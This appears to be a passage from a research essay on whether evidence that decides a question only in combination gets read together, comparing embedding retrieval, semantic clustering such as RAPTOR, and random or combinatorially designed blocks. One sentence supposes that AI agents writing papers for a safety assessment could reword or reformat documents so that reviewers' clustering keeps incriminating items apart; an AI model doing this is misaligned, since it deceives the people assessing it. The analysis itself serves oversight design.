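Walden and colleagues suggest that sentences which support a claim only in combination may each support it weakly or not at all, so a search may rate them as irrelevant. Another possible explanation is that claims that need three sentences are vaguer than claims that need one. They also had a second model reason about each of the top ten sentences from BM25, a keyword search, and reorder them. This raised BM25's overall scores by about 11 points, which put them slightly above ColBERTv2's for claims in the body and about 8 points above for claims in the introduction. However, the second model also judged the sentences one at a time.

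### A theorem about retrieval with single vectors

The best-known theoretical argument against embeddings comes from Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They ask how many numbers an embedding needs if a search is to be able to return every possible set of *k* documents from a corpus of *n*. For each set, there must be some query whose similarity to every document in the set is at least 2γ higher than its similarity to any other document. The number of dimensions, *d*, must then satisfy

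*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of size *k*. The proof shows that the queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in *d* dimensions.

For the example corpus of 2,401 items, with γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 7 dimensions to return any pair and at least 99 to return any set of 49. Common embedding models have several hundred dimensions or more. The formula gives only a minimum, so Weller and colleagues also optimised embeddings directly for the task, without any text. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough to return any pair among about four million documents.

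Real models did much worse. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question had two correct documents. With only 46 documents to search, the best single-vector models placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents and 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly.

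Later work suggests that the number of dimensions is not the main obstacle. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed for the best achievable quality grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) finds that trained models often perform far below what the arrangement of their document embeddings allows, and attributes much of the difficulty to learning where to place queries.

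The theorem also does not show that clustering will separate jointly decisive items. It concerns which sets a query can return, and two items can both rank highly for a query without being similar to each other. If the memo were at (1, 0) and the spreadsheet at (0, 1), their similarity would be 0, but a query at (0.71, 0.71) would have a similarity of 0.71 to each. An investigator could write such a query only after suspecting that the bench had been idle. Clustering also does not have to produce every possible set. It divides the corpus once, so with blocks of 49 each item is grouped with only 48 others, however many dimensions the embeddings have. Weller and colleagues add that their theorem cannot predict which kinds of combination a model will fail on.

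### Whether better embeddings will close the gap

Subtracting from each embedding the average for its format closes part of the gap. In the CLIP experiments by Li and colleagues, this removed most of the drop in mixed collections. It worked less well in tests by Sun and colleagues, where one CLIP model averaged 48 out of 100 on six separate collections and 9 when they were merged with mixed formats. Subtracting the averages raised the score to 36, although some of the remaining loss may come from the larger number of documents. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem further by training models to treat the text, the image and a combination of both as equally good matches for a query.

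Removing the influence of language or source can help just as much. In one multilingual test by Fan and colleagues, the share of searches whose first result was the matching document rose from 18% to 83%. Their method requires a source label for each document, but *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) studies a version that uses clusters of embeddings instead. But in the simplified model above, removing format raises the similarity of the memo and the spreadsheet only from 0.10 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, because their topics still differ.

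Generated descriptions could bring the topics closer. If a language model described the spreadsheet as the power consumption of the brake test bench in early March, the description would share several important terms with the memo. Titiya and colleagues estimate that describing their whole OTT-QA corpus cost only about $24. But the model writes each description without seeing the other document, so it might instead call the spreadsheet a record of electricity use in one building. In the MuSiQue experiment by Zhang and colleagues, topic labels from GPT-4o kept fewer supporting pairs together than ordinary embeddings did.

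Another approach is to train a model on pairs that people have already found to belong together. Dury did this for HotpotQA and raised the share of supporting passages in the top five from 83% to 92%, but the training data included the test pairs. A version trained only on other pairs did not significantly improve results on HotpotQA and lowered them on MuSiQue by 7.6 points. Training on pairs that were merely similar also made the HotpotQA results worse. The model had apparently learned specific associations within the corpus, which does not help with a combination that nobody has found yet.

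Larger models may not solve this either. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, tested embedding models on pairs of facts, one current and one outdated. The largest model was about a hundred times the size of the smallest. The models ranked the current fact higher in 46% to 56% of pairs, about what chance would give, and the largest model did not do best.

Storing several embeddings per document is more promising for small details. The model from Wang and colleagues stores up to 128 per document, so a date in the memo could match a date in the spreadsheet even though their topics differ. But many other documents will mention the same week. ColBERTv2 also uses many embeddings per text, but its scores fell steeply when Walden and colleagues tested it on claims that needed several sentences.

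Differences of format and language will probably matter less as these methods improve. Supplying a missing inference is harder, because whether two items are jointly decisive depends on the question, and an ordinary embedding is fixed before the question is asked. A language model given the question could describe each document by what it implies about the brake tests, and might well note that a bench without power cannot test anything. That would make the descriptions of the memo and the spreadsheet much more alike, but only if the model identified the meter readings as relevant before seeing the memo.

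## Semantic clustering: what it keeps together and what it separates

Even when the similarity between every two items is known, dividing them into blocks requires deciding where one group ends and the next begins, and keeping every group small enough for a reader. In *RAPTOR*, Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) describe a complete procedure for this, which they built to help language models answer questions about long texts.

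### From embeddings to blocks

RAPTOR first splits the text into chunks of about 100 tokens, without breaking sentences, and embeds each chunk. When embeddings have many dimensions, the distances between them don't reliably show which chunks belong together. RAPTOR therefore uses the program UMAP to map the embeddings into fewer dimensions, keeping each chunk near its closest neighbours as far as possible. It does this at two scales, first to find broad themes and then to find smaller groups within each theme.

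The clustering step treats the chunks as points drawn from *K* overlapping clouds. The probability density at a point *x* is

P(*x*) = π₁N(*x*; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(*x*; μ_K, Σ_K)

where π is a cloud's share of the points, μ is its centre, Σ describes its spread, and N is the bell-shaped normal distribution. A chunk that lies between two clouds can belong to both. More clouds always fit the points at least as well, so RAPTOR chooses the number that gives the lowest value of

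*m* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

where *n* is the number of chunks, *m* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, and *L* measures how well the best version fits. The first term penalises extra clouds and the second rewards a better fit.

Neither formula limits the size of a cluster. If a cluster is too long for the model that writes the summaries, RAPTOR clusters its members again. The model then summarises each cluster, and RAPTOR embeds the summaries and repeats the cycle until no further grouping is possible. In Sarthi and colleagues' experiments, a cluster had 6.7 members on average, and a summary was about 28% as long as the text it replaced. To answer a question, RAPTOR searches the chunks and all levels of summaries together and passes on roughly the 20 closest matches.

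With blocks of 49, the example corpus of 2,401 items would need only two levels. On the first, 49 readers summarise 49 items each, and on the second, one more reader combines their summaries. Only on the first level can a single reader see both the brake-test memo and the spreadsheet of meter readings in their original form.

*ReadingMachine* applies similar steps to a whole collection of documents. In its one large trial, on industrial policy, a language model extracted 17,752 short claims that bore on the user's research questions. The system embedded the claims, reduced the dimensions with UMAP and grouped the claims with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves isolated points as outliers. This produced 169 clusters, or about 105 claims per cluster. To divide an oversized cluster, the system places a starting point in each of its densest parts, then cycles through these points, assigning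 each one the nearest unassigned claim. A model summarises the clusters in an order that puts similar ones next to each other, and is given the last five summaries as it writes the next.

According to the paper, similarity in meaning need not match the way ideas fit together, so the system uses the clusters only as a first draft. A model proposes a list of themes from the summaries, with a separate category for conflicts, and then assigns every claim to one or more themes. Two claims from different clusters can therefore end up under the same theme. The run took about 14 hours and cost about $300. Research staff at Oxfam America found the result coherent, but nobody has formally evaluated it.

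The meter readings might not reach the clustering step, because the model extracts explicit claims that bear on a research question, and a column of zeros contains no explicit claim about brake tests. The model extracted no claims from 23 of the 175 documents collected for the trial. The system also clusters the claims for each research question separately, so a claim that bears on only one question cannot share a cluster with a claim that bears only on another.

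Cluster sizes can be very uneven. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track*, Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) sorted 26.6 million web pages by topic into 1,500 clusters, each meant to be the only source of documents for one simulated expert. They then had to split clusters of more than 100,000 pages and merge those of fewer than 1,000, which left 1,131 clusters.

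Splitting and merging clusters both make similarity a less reliable guide to which items share a block. Suppose the brake company's files contain 294 memos about brake parts, enough to fill six blocks of 49. If the memos were divided among the blocks at random, two that contradict each other would have a 48/293 chance, about 16%, of sharing a block. Dividing them by finer similarities should do better, but some similar pairs will still be separated. Merging several small clusters into one block has the opposite effect, and may accidentally bring together a few pairs that have little in common.

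### What similarity brings together

Clustering is good at putting duplicates together. Duplicates that are read separately can badly mislead a judge who sees only the readers' reports. Suppose three memos repeat one witness's statement, which by itself raises the probability of falsification from 0.10 to 0.31. A reader who has all three can see that they repeat each other. If three readers each have one memo and the judge treats their reports as independent, the judge will raise the probability to 0.88. The alignment papers that share one theory of how AI agents behave pose the same danger. A reader who has them all in one block can notice the shared theory, but clustering will group them only if the theory shows in their wording.

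Semantic clustering also helps with corroboration and with contradictions on a single topic. Two accounts of the same meeting will usually share names, dates and vocabulary, so they go to one reader, who can compare them line by line. The two abstracts about smoking and kidney cancer also share vocabulary, so clustering does keep some jointly decisive items together.

Semantic blocks are also easy to name. In *Topic-based Index Partitions for Efficient and Effective Selective Search*, Kulkarni and Callan (2010) divided 50 million web pages into 100 topical groups and listed each group's most typical words. One list began with "recipe", "food" and "cook", another with "law", "patent" and "attorney", and most groups had a recognisable topic. Names make it possible to send financial tables to an accountant, or to ask the reader of one block a further question. A shared subject also helps with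 merging, because a summary of 49 related items can state what they have in common rather than list them, as a summary of unrelated items probably would.

### The cluster hypothesis

This rule assumes what search researchers call the cluster hypothesis, that closely similar documents tend to be relevant to the same requests. Kurland (2014), in *The cluster hypothesis in information retrieval*, describes it as one of the field's most fundamental and influential hypotheses. One can test it on a collection by checking whether pairs of documents that are both relevant to a request are usually more similar than pairs in which only one is relevant. If they are, someone who has found one good cluster can ignore most of the others.

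Complementary evidence undermines the hypothesis in two ways. First, the people who judge relevance for tests of the hypothesis normally look at one document at a time. Someone asked whether a spreadsheet of electricity readings is relevant to a request about brake tests would probably say no. The hypothesis could then hold for every document marked as relevant and still give no reason to expect the memo and the spreadsheet to be in the same cluster.

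Second, the hypothesis describes only a tendency. A tendency is enough for most searches, where someone who misses a few relevant documents can use others, but a single decisive pair may be an exception.

### Topical and random shards in search

Researchers in distributed search have directly compared topical and random groups. Large search systems divide a collection into parts called shards, store them on different computers, and normally send each query to all of them. Kulkarni and Callan tested whether searching a few shards would be enough. They divided 25 million pages from US government websites into 100 shards in three ways: at random, by web address, and by topic. To form the topical shards, they clustered a sample of 0.1% of the pages by word frequencies, then added each remaining page to the cluster it matched best.

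For each of 150 queries, an algorithm estimated which shards held the most relevant pages. The scores below are the average share of the first ten results that were relevant. Searching the whole collection scored 0.530.

| Shards searched | Random | By web address | By topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.169 | 0.236 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 0.419 | 0.511 |
| 5 | 0.338 | 0.456 | 0.520 |
| 15 | 0.411 | 0.507 | 0.530 |

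Searching a single topical shard worked almost as well as searching the whole collection. On a larger collection of 504 million pages in 500 shards, searching the best three topical shards worked better than a full search, scoring 0.182 against 0.142. This was apparently because the narrower search left out misleading pages.

These results support the cluster hypothesis for ordinary relevance, but they are little help in judging random blocks as a way to read evidence. A query had 179 relevant pages on average, so a random shard held about 1.8 of them and could fill only about 18% of the top ten places. The random shard's score of 0.169 was close to that limit. Random shards did badly because the search skipped the other 99, whereas a scheme for reading evidence has a reader for every block.

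The score also does not show whether any particular page is missing. Ten relevant pages are enough for a perfect result, so a topical shard could lack 169 of the 179 and still score perfectly. A search for one pair of pages that decides a question only in combination fails if either page is missing.

### Pairs that clustering never brings together

Any division of the example corpus into 49 blocks of 49 items puts 57,624 pairs of items together, or 2% of all possible pairs. The rule for filling the blocks determines only which pairs these are, and with semantic clustering nearly all of them are pairs of similar items.

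Specialists in record linkage, who look for records of the same person in different databases, have a measure for what such a choice loses. Comparing every record with every other takes too long, so their software compares only records that share some feature, such as a postcode. Pairs completeness is the share of true pairs that this grouping keeps together:

pairs completeness = true pairs within a group / all true pairs

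If 1,000 people appear in both databases and grouping by postcode keeps 900 of the pairs together, pairs completeness is 90%. The software cannot find the other 100, however carefully it compares records within each group. Specialists weigh this loss against the reduction ratio, the share of all possible pairs that the software can skip. For the 49 blocks, that share is 98%.

Pairs completeness can be high in record linkage because two records of one person usually share several features. Supporting passages for multi-step questions have less in common. In the MuSiQue experiment by Zhang and colleagues, clustering by embeddings kept 19% of the supporting pairs together, a pairs completeness of 0.19.

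Running a deterministic clustering algorithm again on the same embeddings produces the same blocks, so it does not recover the missing pairs. Many algorithms start from randomly chosen points, so their clusters vary a little from run to run, but this mainly helps pairs near a boundary. A pair that shares a block in half of all runs has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of doing so at least once in three independent runs. A pair that is far apart has almost no chance in any run, and a hundred runs would hardly improve it. Random assignment gives every pair the same chance in every round, so each extra round helps the memo and the spreadsheet as much as any other pair.

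Changing what counts as similar can help more. Record linkage often involves grouping the records several times by different features, for example first by postcode and then by date of birth. The second grouping can match two records of someone who has moved house, which the first would miss. If each grouping keeps 90% of the true pairs and the misses are independent, the two together keep 99%.

The same approach could find the falsified test records. Suppose the 2,401 items refer to 49 weeks, with 49 items for each week. A second round that groups items by week would then always put the memo and the spreadsheet in the same block. The grouping would have to use the week a document discusses, since the company may have written the memo months later. Grouping by company name would bring together the bank record and the company register that link the brake manufacturer to the safety inspector.

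It is hard to know which feature to use for clustering. The memo that cancels a contract and the table that lists a later payment may have no name, date or number in common. Different measures of similarity also tend to miss the same pairs. In the MuSiQue experiment, embeddings kept 19% of the supporting pairs together and topic labels kept 14%. If their misses had been independent, the two methods combined would have caught about 30% of the pairs (1 − 0.81 × 0.86). The actual figure was 23%, so a second round of reading based on topic labels would have added only four percentage points.

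### Tests of RAPTOR's clusters

Sarthi and colleagues compared RAPTOR's clusters with runs of seven consecutive chunks on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts that average roughly 5,000 tokens. Accuracy was 56.6% with clustering and 55.8% with consecutive chunks. Searching the chunks without any summaries gave 54.9%, so about half of RAPTOR's small advantage came from having summaries at all. Sarthi and colleagues regard the result as clear support for clustering, but they report no significance test for the 0.8-point difference. Consecutive chunks are usually about the same thing, so the experiment compared two ways of keeping related text together and did not include random groups.

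Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, built a RAPTOR tree for five books and tested it with 113 queries. Each query had one correct chapter, and a method succeeded if any result it returned came mainly from that chapter. RAPTOR succeeded on 84.1% of the queries, compared with 80.5% for flat retrieval, a plain search for the most similar passages. This four-query difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), even though RAPTOR returned eight results per query and flat retrieval only five. RAPTOR's success rate rose to 94.7% when a summary counted for every chapter it drew on, but Singh and Weems discount this figure because some summaries covered most of a book.

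Neither experiment tests evidence that decides a question only in combination. Singh and Weems measured whether a search finds the right chapter, and one good passage is enough for that. The QuALITY questions can require an understanding of the whole text, but they were not selected so that two passages would settle the answer together when neither helps alone.

*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a question about Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, divided into 46 letters, diaries and other documents. The question is whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. In the last entry of a ship's log, the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel when his strength fails. A newspaper reports that the ship arrived with an unnamed corpse lashed to the helm. Only the two documents together establish that the captain died. None of the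 nine existing systems compared, including RAPTOR, identified all the victims.

Theologitis and colleagues attribute RAPTOR's failure to its summaries, which were written without knowledge of the question and left out how many people had sailed and which of them had died. Clustering may not have been at fault, because both documents concern the same ship and could well have been in the same cluster.

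RAPTOR also did badly on Loong, a set of questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. It answered 51.3% of the questions that required finding evidence in one document, but only 2.0% of those that required a chain of reasoning across documents. To keep the cost down, Theologitis and colleagues allowed clusters of up to 40,000 tokens and summaries of only about 400, so the summaries must have lost a great deal of detail. ReadAgent, a system that summarises pages in their original order without knowing the question, scored 18.5% on the chain-of-reasoning questions. But it can reopen a few of the original pages before it answers, which may explain its advantage better than the way it groups the text.

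## Random assignment: the chance that items meet and the cost of raising it

Shuffling the corpus and cutting it into blocks makes the brake-test memo as likely to share a block with the spreadsheet of meter readings as with any other document. The chance that they share a block is low, but anyone can calculate it in advance, and each further round of reading raises it by a known amount.

### The chance that a combination shares a block

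Suppose a corpus has *n* items in blocks of *s*. Once the memo has a place, *n* − 1 places remain for the spreadsheet, and *s* − 1 of them are in the memo's block. The chance that the two meet is therefore (*s* − 1)/(*n* − 1). If they do meet, a third item has *s* − 2 suitable places out of the remaining *n* − 2, and so on. The chance that *m* given items all share a block is

*p* = (*s* − 1)(*s* − 2)…(*s* − *m* + 1) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *m* + 1))

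For the example corpus of 2,401 items in blocks of 49, *p* is 48/2,400, or 0.02, for a pair, (48 × 47)/(2,400 × 2,399), or about 0.0004, for a triple, and about 0.0000075 for four items. All the figures for the example corpus are calculated this way, not measured in experiments. They cover only the chance that one reader receives the whole combination, and that reader may still fail to notice it.

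If someone reshuffles the corpus for every round, the chance that the combination has shared a block at least once after *R* rounds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*

A pair needs 149 rounds to have a 95% chance of meeting. Each round requires reading the whole corpus of 2.4 million tokens, so 149 rounds take about 358 million tokens. A triple needs about 7,600 rounds, or 18 billion tokens, for the same chance. The first 50 rounds bring a pair's chance to 64%, and the next 50 add only 23 percentage points.

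Researchers in numerical optimisation have met the same problem. Their algorithms can have to adjust a thousand variables, which are divided into smaller groups, and the algorithms work better when variables that affect each other are in the same group. *Cooperative Co-evolution for Large Scale Optimization Through More frequent Random Grouping* (Omidvar, Li and colleagues, 2010) calculates how often random grouping achieves this. When 1,000 variables are randomly divided into 10 groups in each of 50 rounds, two interacting variables have a 96.62% chance of being in the same group at least twice, but four have only a 4.88% chance of all being in the same group even once.

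To raise the chance, Omidvar and colleagues regrouped the variables far more often. With 10,000 rounds, even five variables have about a 60% chance of meeting in the same group. This took no extra computation because they did less work between regroupings. Reading evidence doesn't allow this saving, because every new round requires reading the whole corpus again.

*Surrogate Model Assisted Cooperative Coevolution for Large Scale Optimization* (2018) reports that some later methods first look for interactions between variables and then group the variables to match. An optimisation program can calculate whether two variables interact, but the equivalent test for two documents is to read them together, which is what the blocks are supposed to arrange.

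### Every block of 49 contains 1,176 pairs

A block of 49 items contains 49 × 48/2 = 1,176 pairs, whether someone filled it by topic, by date or at random, so one round brings together 57,624 pairs under any assignment rule. A rule does better than chance if jointly decisive pairs are more common among these pairs than among all pairs in the corpus.

Semantic clustering favours pairs of similar items, whereas a round of random assignment gives every pair the same chance of being read together, including the many pairs that nobody would think to compare.

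Repeated random rounds waste some of this reading on pairs that have already met. Fifty rounds produce 50 × 57,624 = 2,881,200 meetings, exactly the number of pairs in the corpus, but about 36% of the pairs still have not met because others have met more than once.

### Designed rounds

A combinatorial rule can avoid the repeats. The smallest useful example has nine items in blocks of three:

| Round | First block | Second block | Third block |
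|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |

Each item appears once in every round, and after four rounds each of the 36 pairs has met exactly once. If the nine numbers are written in a square, the groups in the first round are its rows, those in the second are its columns, and those in the other two are its diagonals, which wrap around at the edges.

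*Assignment Problems of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce* (Afrati, Dolev and colleagues, 2015) describes the general method, which Afrati and Ullman had devised earlier. The method arranges *q*² items in a square with *q* rows and *q* columns, both numbered from 0. In one round, each column is a block. In each of the other *q* rounds, numbered *t* = 0 to *q* − 1, the item in row *i* and column *j* goes to the block whose number is the remainder when *i* + *tj* is divided by *q*. If *q* is prime, any two items in different columns get the same remainder, and so meet, for exactly one value of *t*. Two items in the same column meet only in the round where each column is a block. Every pair therefore meets exactly once in the *q* + 1 rounds.

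The remainder rule fails for the example corpus, a 49 by 49 square, because 49 (7 × 7) is not prime. The items in row 0 of columns 0 and 7 would meet seven times, because 7*t* is a multiple of 49 for *t* = 0, 7, 14 and so on. The item in row 0 of column 0 and the item in row 1 of column 7 would never meet, because 1 + 7*t* is never a multiple of 49.

One solution is to label the rows and columns with a different set of 49 numbers. These have the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* run from 0 to 6, i² is −1, and multiples of 7 count as zero. The method works with these numbers because they can be divided by anything except zero. The result is an affine plane of order 49. It has 2,450 blocks in 50 rounds, and every pair of items appears together in exactly one block.

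Another solution, which needs only ordinary remainders, is to put the 49 by 49 square in the corner of an empty 53 by 53 square and apply the rule for 53, which is prime. This takes 54 rounds instead of 50, but no block has more than 49 items and every pair still meets exactly once.

| Rounds | Tokens read | Pairs covered, random | Pairs covered, designed | Triples covered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
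| 1 | 2.4 million | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 24 million | 18% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 48 million | 33% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 120 million | 64% | 100% | 1.9% |
| 149 | 358 million | 95% | 100% | 5.7% |

Designed rounds have little advantage early on, because the first random rounds seldom repeat a pair. They also have almost no advantage for triples. After all 50 designed rounds, 1.96% of triples have shared a block, compared with 1.94% after 50 random rounds. In the example of the family that takes one holiday a year, each pair of the three documents would meet in a different block, and no two of the documents conflict.

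*JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) used both kinds of round to rank search results with language models. Each model call ranks one block, and an algorithm combines the block rankings into one list. Designs in which every pair shares a block take many calls, can be hard to construct and do not exist for some sizes, so Dedov tried designs that take fewer calls. In a simulation with 55 items in 11 blocks of 10, he scored each method out of 1 on how well it recovered the top of the true order. A design in which any two blocks share exactly one item scored 0.87. Shuffling the list twice and cutting it into blocks scored 0.86. Drawing blocks at random, without ensuring that every item appeared equally often, scored 0.74.

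Random assignment has to mean shuffling the corpus and cutting it into blocks, so that each round includes every item. If someone instead drew 49 blocks of 49 independently from the example corpus, about 36% of the items would be in no block.

The near tie between the first two methods does not carry over to evidence. A ranking algorithm can infer that A is better than C if one block shows that A is better than B and another shows that B is better than C. A third document does not usually link the memo to the spreadsheet in this way, so if the two are never placed together, what they show in combination is usually lost.

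### The least reading that covers every pair

No layout with blocks of 49 can cover all the pairs in fewer than 50 rounds, because the memo has to meet 2,400 other items and meets only 48 in each round (2,400/48 = 50). Computer scientists studied this limit for MapReduce, a system that spreads a calculation over many computers. They call the average number of times the system copies each input the replication rate. Here, each round reads the corpus once, so the replication rate equals the number of rounds.

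Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation*, give a general formula. Suppose *C* combinations have to meet, and a block of *s* items can contain at most *g*(*s*) of them. The replication rate *r* must then satisfy

*r* ≥ *s* × *C* / (*g*(*s*) × *n*)

provided that *g*(*s*)/*s* grows with *s*. For pairs, *C* is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 and *g*(*s*) is *s*(*s* − 1)/2, which gives (*n* − 1)/(*s* − 1), or 50. For triples, the same steps give (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/((*s* − 1)(*s* − 2)), or at least 2,553 rounds. That would be about six billion tokens for a corpus of 2.4 million, so covering every triple is out of reach with blocks of this size, however well someone designs the rounds.

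Both limits are 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the combination shares a block in one random round. It takes about 3/*p* independent random rounds to reach 95%. Designing the rounds therefore cuts the reading to about a third, but the number of rounds needed still rises steeply from pairs to triples because *p* falls.

Larger blocks help much more. *Designing Good MapReduce Algorithms* (Ullman, 2012) describes Stanford students who looked for pairs of drugs that cause side effects in combination. They had one record for each of 6,500 drugs and needed to compare every pair. Their first plan gave each pair its own block, so the system had to copy every record 6,499 times, and the job failed. They then put the drugs into 65 groups of 100 and made a block from every pair of groups. This needed only 64 copies of each record, and the job finished easily. The students confirmed known interactions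 and found several suspicious new ones.

The same issue arises with language models. In *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently*, Trummer (2025) studies software that matches rows of two tables by a condition written in ordinary language. Many such systems call the model once for every pair of rows. Trummer instead puts batches of rows from both tables into one prompt, asks for all the matches, and uses formulas to choose a batch size that fits the model's limits. This reduces the cost significantly. For the example corpus, reading each pair separately would take about 5.8 billion tokens, 48 times as many as 50 designed rounds.

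The method for squares also works with groups of items. With the example corpus divided into nine groups of about 267 items, the small table for nine items gives a complete plan of 12 blocks over four rounds, with three groups in each block. Each block is about 801,000 tokens, which fits within Claude Fable 5.2's limit.

| Items per block | Designed rounds to cover every pair | Blocks read | Tokens read | Random rounds for 95% |
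|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 50 | 2,450 | 120 million | 149 |
| 343 | 8 | 56 | 19 million | 20 |
| about 800 | 4 | 12 | 9.6 million | 8 |

The largest blocks would be best if a model always connected the two documents when it had both. But it may miss the connection when they are among 800 others, and the number of pairs it would have to consider in each block rises from 1,176 to about 320,000.

Another way to save reading would be to cover only the relevant pairs. Ullman and Ullman (2016), in *Some Pairs Problems*, analyse this for two lists of inputs, such as 1,200 memos and 1,200 spreadsheets. If each block holds 24 of each, bringing every memo together with every spreadsheet takes 50 copies of each document. Giving each relevant pair its own block takes fewer copies only if fewer than 60,000 of the 1.44 million pairs are relevant. Ullman and Ullman prove that for some sets of relevant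 pairs, no plan does much better than whichever of these two takes fewer copies.

A better plan is possible if the relevant pairs follow a pattern. Semantic clustering, for example, relies on the items in each relevant pair being similar. An investigator can give each relevant pair its own block only after learning which pairs are relevant. Without a list of those pairs or a pattern, the investigator has to cover every pair to guarantee that the relevant items meet.

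### How many random rounds match one clustered round

The two rules are easiest to compare by asking how many content-blind rounds it takes to match one round of clustering. If clustering puts a share *c* of the jointly decisive pairs in the same block, random assignment needs ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *p*) rounds to match it, and designed rounds need *c*/*p*. With *p* = 0.02, and rounding up, this gives:

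| Decisive pairs that clustering keeps together | Random rounds to match | Designed rounds to match |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 6 | 5 |
| 19% | 11 | 10 |
| 40% | 26 | 20 |
| 80% | 80 | 40 |

If clustering keeps 40% of the decisive pairs together, it needs 2.4 million tokens to match what random assignment does with 62 million. Clustering is then certainly the better choice when only one or two rounds are possible. Even at 19%, the share that Zhang, Choubey and colleagues measured for supporting passages in MuSiQue, clustering would match about ten rounds of random assignment. This comparison is only rough because their clusters were a different size.

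If clustering has less than a 2% chance of putting two items in the same block, a single random round is more likely to bring them together. The chance can easily be that low for pairs that differ in both topic and format, because clustering fills each item's block with others more similar to it. If it put all the spreadsheets in one set of blocks and all the memos in another, no memo would ever meet a spreadsheet.

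The share *c* is also an average over pairs, and under a fixed clustering each pair either shares a block or does not. An investigator who hopes to find any one of many decisive pairs can rely on that average, but the judge in the brake case needs one particular pair, which may have no chance of meeting even if the clustering keeps 40% of pairs together on average.

Random assignment does much better when any of many pairs would be enough. Suppose the corpus contains five articles for each half of Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, so that any of 25 pairs could suggest the link. The chance that at least one pair lands in the same block is about 40% in one random round and 97% after seven.

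### What a known probability allows

With random assignment, a judge can work out how much an unsuccessful search should count. Suppose the judge starts with a probability of 0.10 that the corpus contains a pair that would prove falsification, and that readers always notice such a pair when they have it. If 50 random rounds find nothing, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.364) / (0.10 × 0.364 + 0.90) ≈ 0.04

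where 0.364 is the chance that a given pair has not yet met. After 50 designed rounds, the probability would be zero. After a clustered round that finds nothing, the judge cannot do this calculation without knowing what share of such pairs the clusters keep together. That share depends on the very pairs that nobody has found.

A random round also provides a fair sample of all the pairs in the corpus. If the readers in one round find three pairs of documents that contradict each other, the best estimate for the whole corpus is 3/0.02, or 150. The range around that estimate is wide, from about 30 to 440, but it narrows with more rounds. Three contradictions found by clustering would show only that at least three exist, since similar documents may contradict each other more or less often than dissimilar ones.

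These calculations are valid only if the person in charge accepts the first shuffle. Someone who can reshuffle until the memo and the spreadsheet land in different blocks controls the outcome as fully as someone who fills the blocks by hand. To prevent this, the parties could agree on the shuffling program in advance and take its starting number from a public lottery.

### Why the writers of the evidence cannot predict the blocks

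Whoever wrote the evidence may want to keep two documents apart. If the company knows that investigators will cluster its files with a common embedding model, it can run the model itself and see which documents are close together. It could then save the meter readings as a scanned image, or surround the date in the memo with several paragraphs about staff parking. Either change would make the two documents less similar without stating anything false. AI agents would have the same opportunity under the plan that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine, in which the agents write the research papers that a safety assessment depends on.

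If someone shuffles the corpus after the documents are final, their wording and format can't affect which ones meet. A complete set of designed rounds doesn't need to be secret, because every pair will meet. If the budget covers only ten of the 50 rounds, the documents' places in the square should be random. Otherwise, the company could number its files so that the two documents meet in a round that nobody will read.

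Random assignment protects against tricks of wording, but the company still has two ways to lower the odds that the incriminating documents meet. It can add irrelevant files. Doubling the corpus halves the chance that a given pair meets in a round and doubles the reading per round, so covering every pair takes four times as much reading. The company can also spread the incriminating facts over three documents instead of two, which cuts the chance of a meeting by a factor of about fifty, and random assignment offers no protection against this.

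### Selecting items from random blocks

Reading every pair is unnecessary if the aim is to pick a small set of useful items and each item's usefulness can largely be judged on its own. Readers can choose the best items from their own blocks, and a judge can then choose from those. Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam (2015) prove in *Randomized Composable Core-sets for Distributed Submodular Maximization* that this works well when items are assigned to blocks at random. A core-set is a small selection that stands in for a larger collection. It is composable if the selections from separate blocks can be merged and still represent the whole corpus.

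Let *f*(*S*) be the value of a set of items *S*, and suppose that adding items never lowers it. The theorem requires diminishing returns: an item *x* must add at least as much to a small set *X* as to any larger set *Y* that contains *X*. In symbols,

*f*(*X* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*Y*)

Two witness statements that repeat each other are a simple example, because the second adds less once the judge has the first.

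Suppose the judge wants the best *k* items. Each reader builds a selection of *k* items by repeatedly adding the one that raises *f* most. Averaged over the random assignments, either the merged selections or one reader's selection will contain *k* items worth at least a third as much as the best possible set. If the judge then selects *k* of the merged items the same way, the better of the judge's selection and the best single reader's is worth on average at least 0.27 times as much as the best possible set. If readers can pass on up to four times as many items and the judge uses an improved final step, this rises to nearly 0.545. These guarantees do not weaken as the number of blocks grows.

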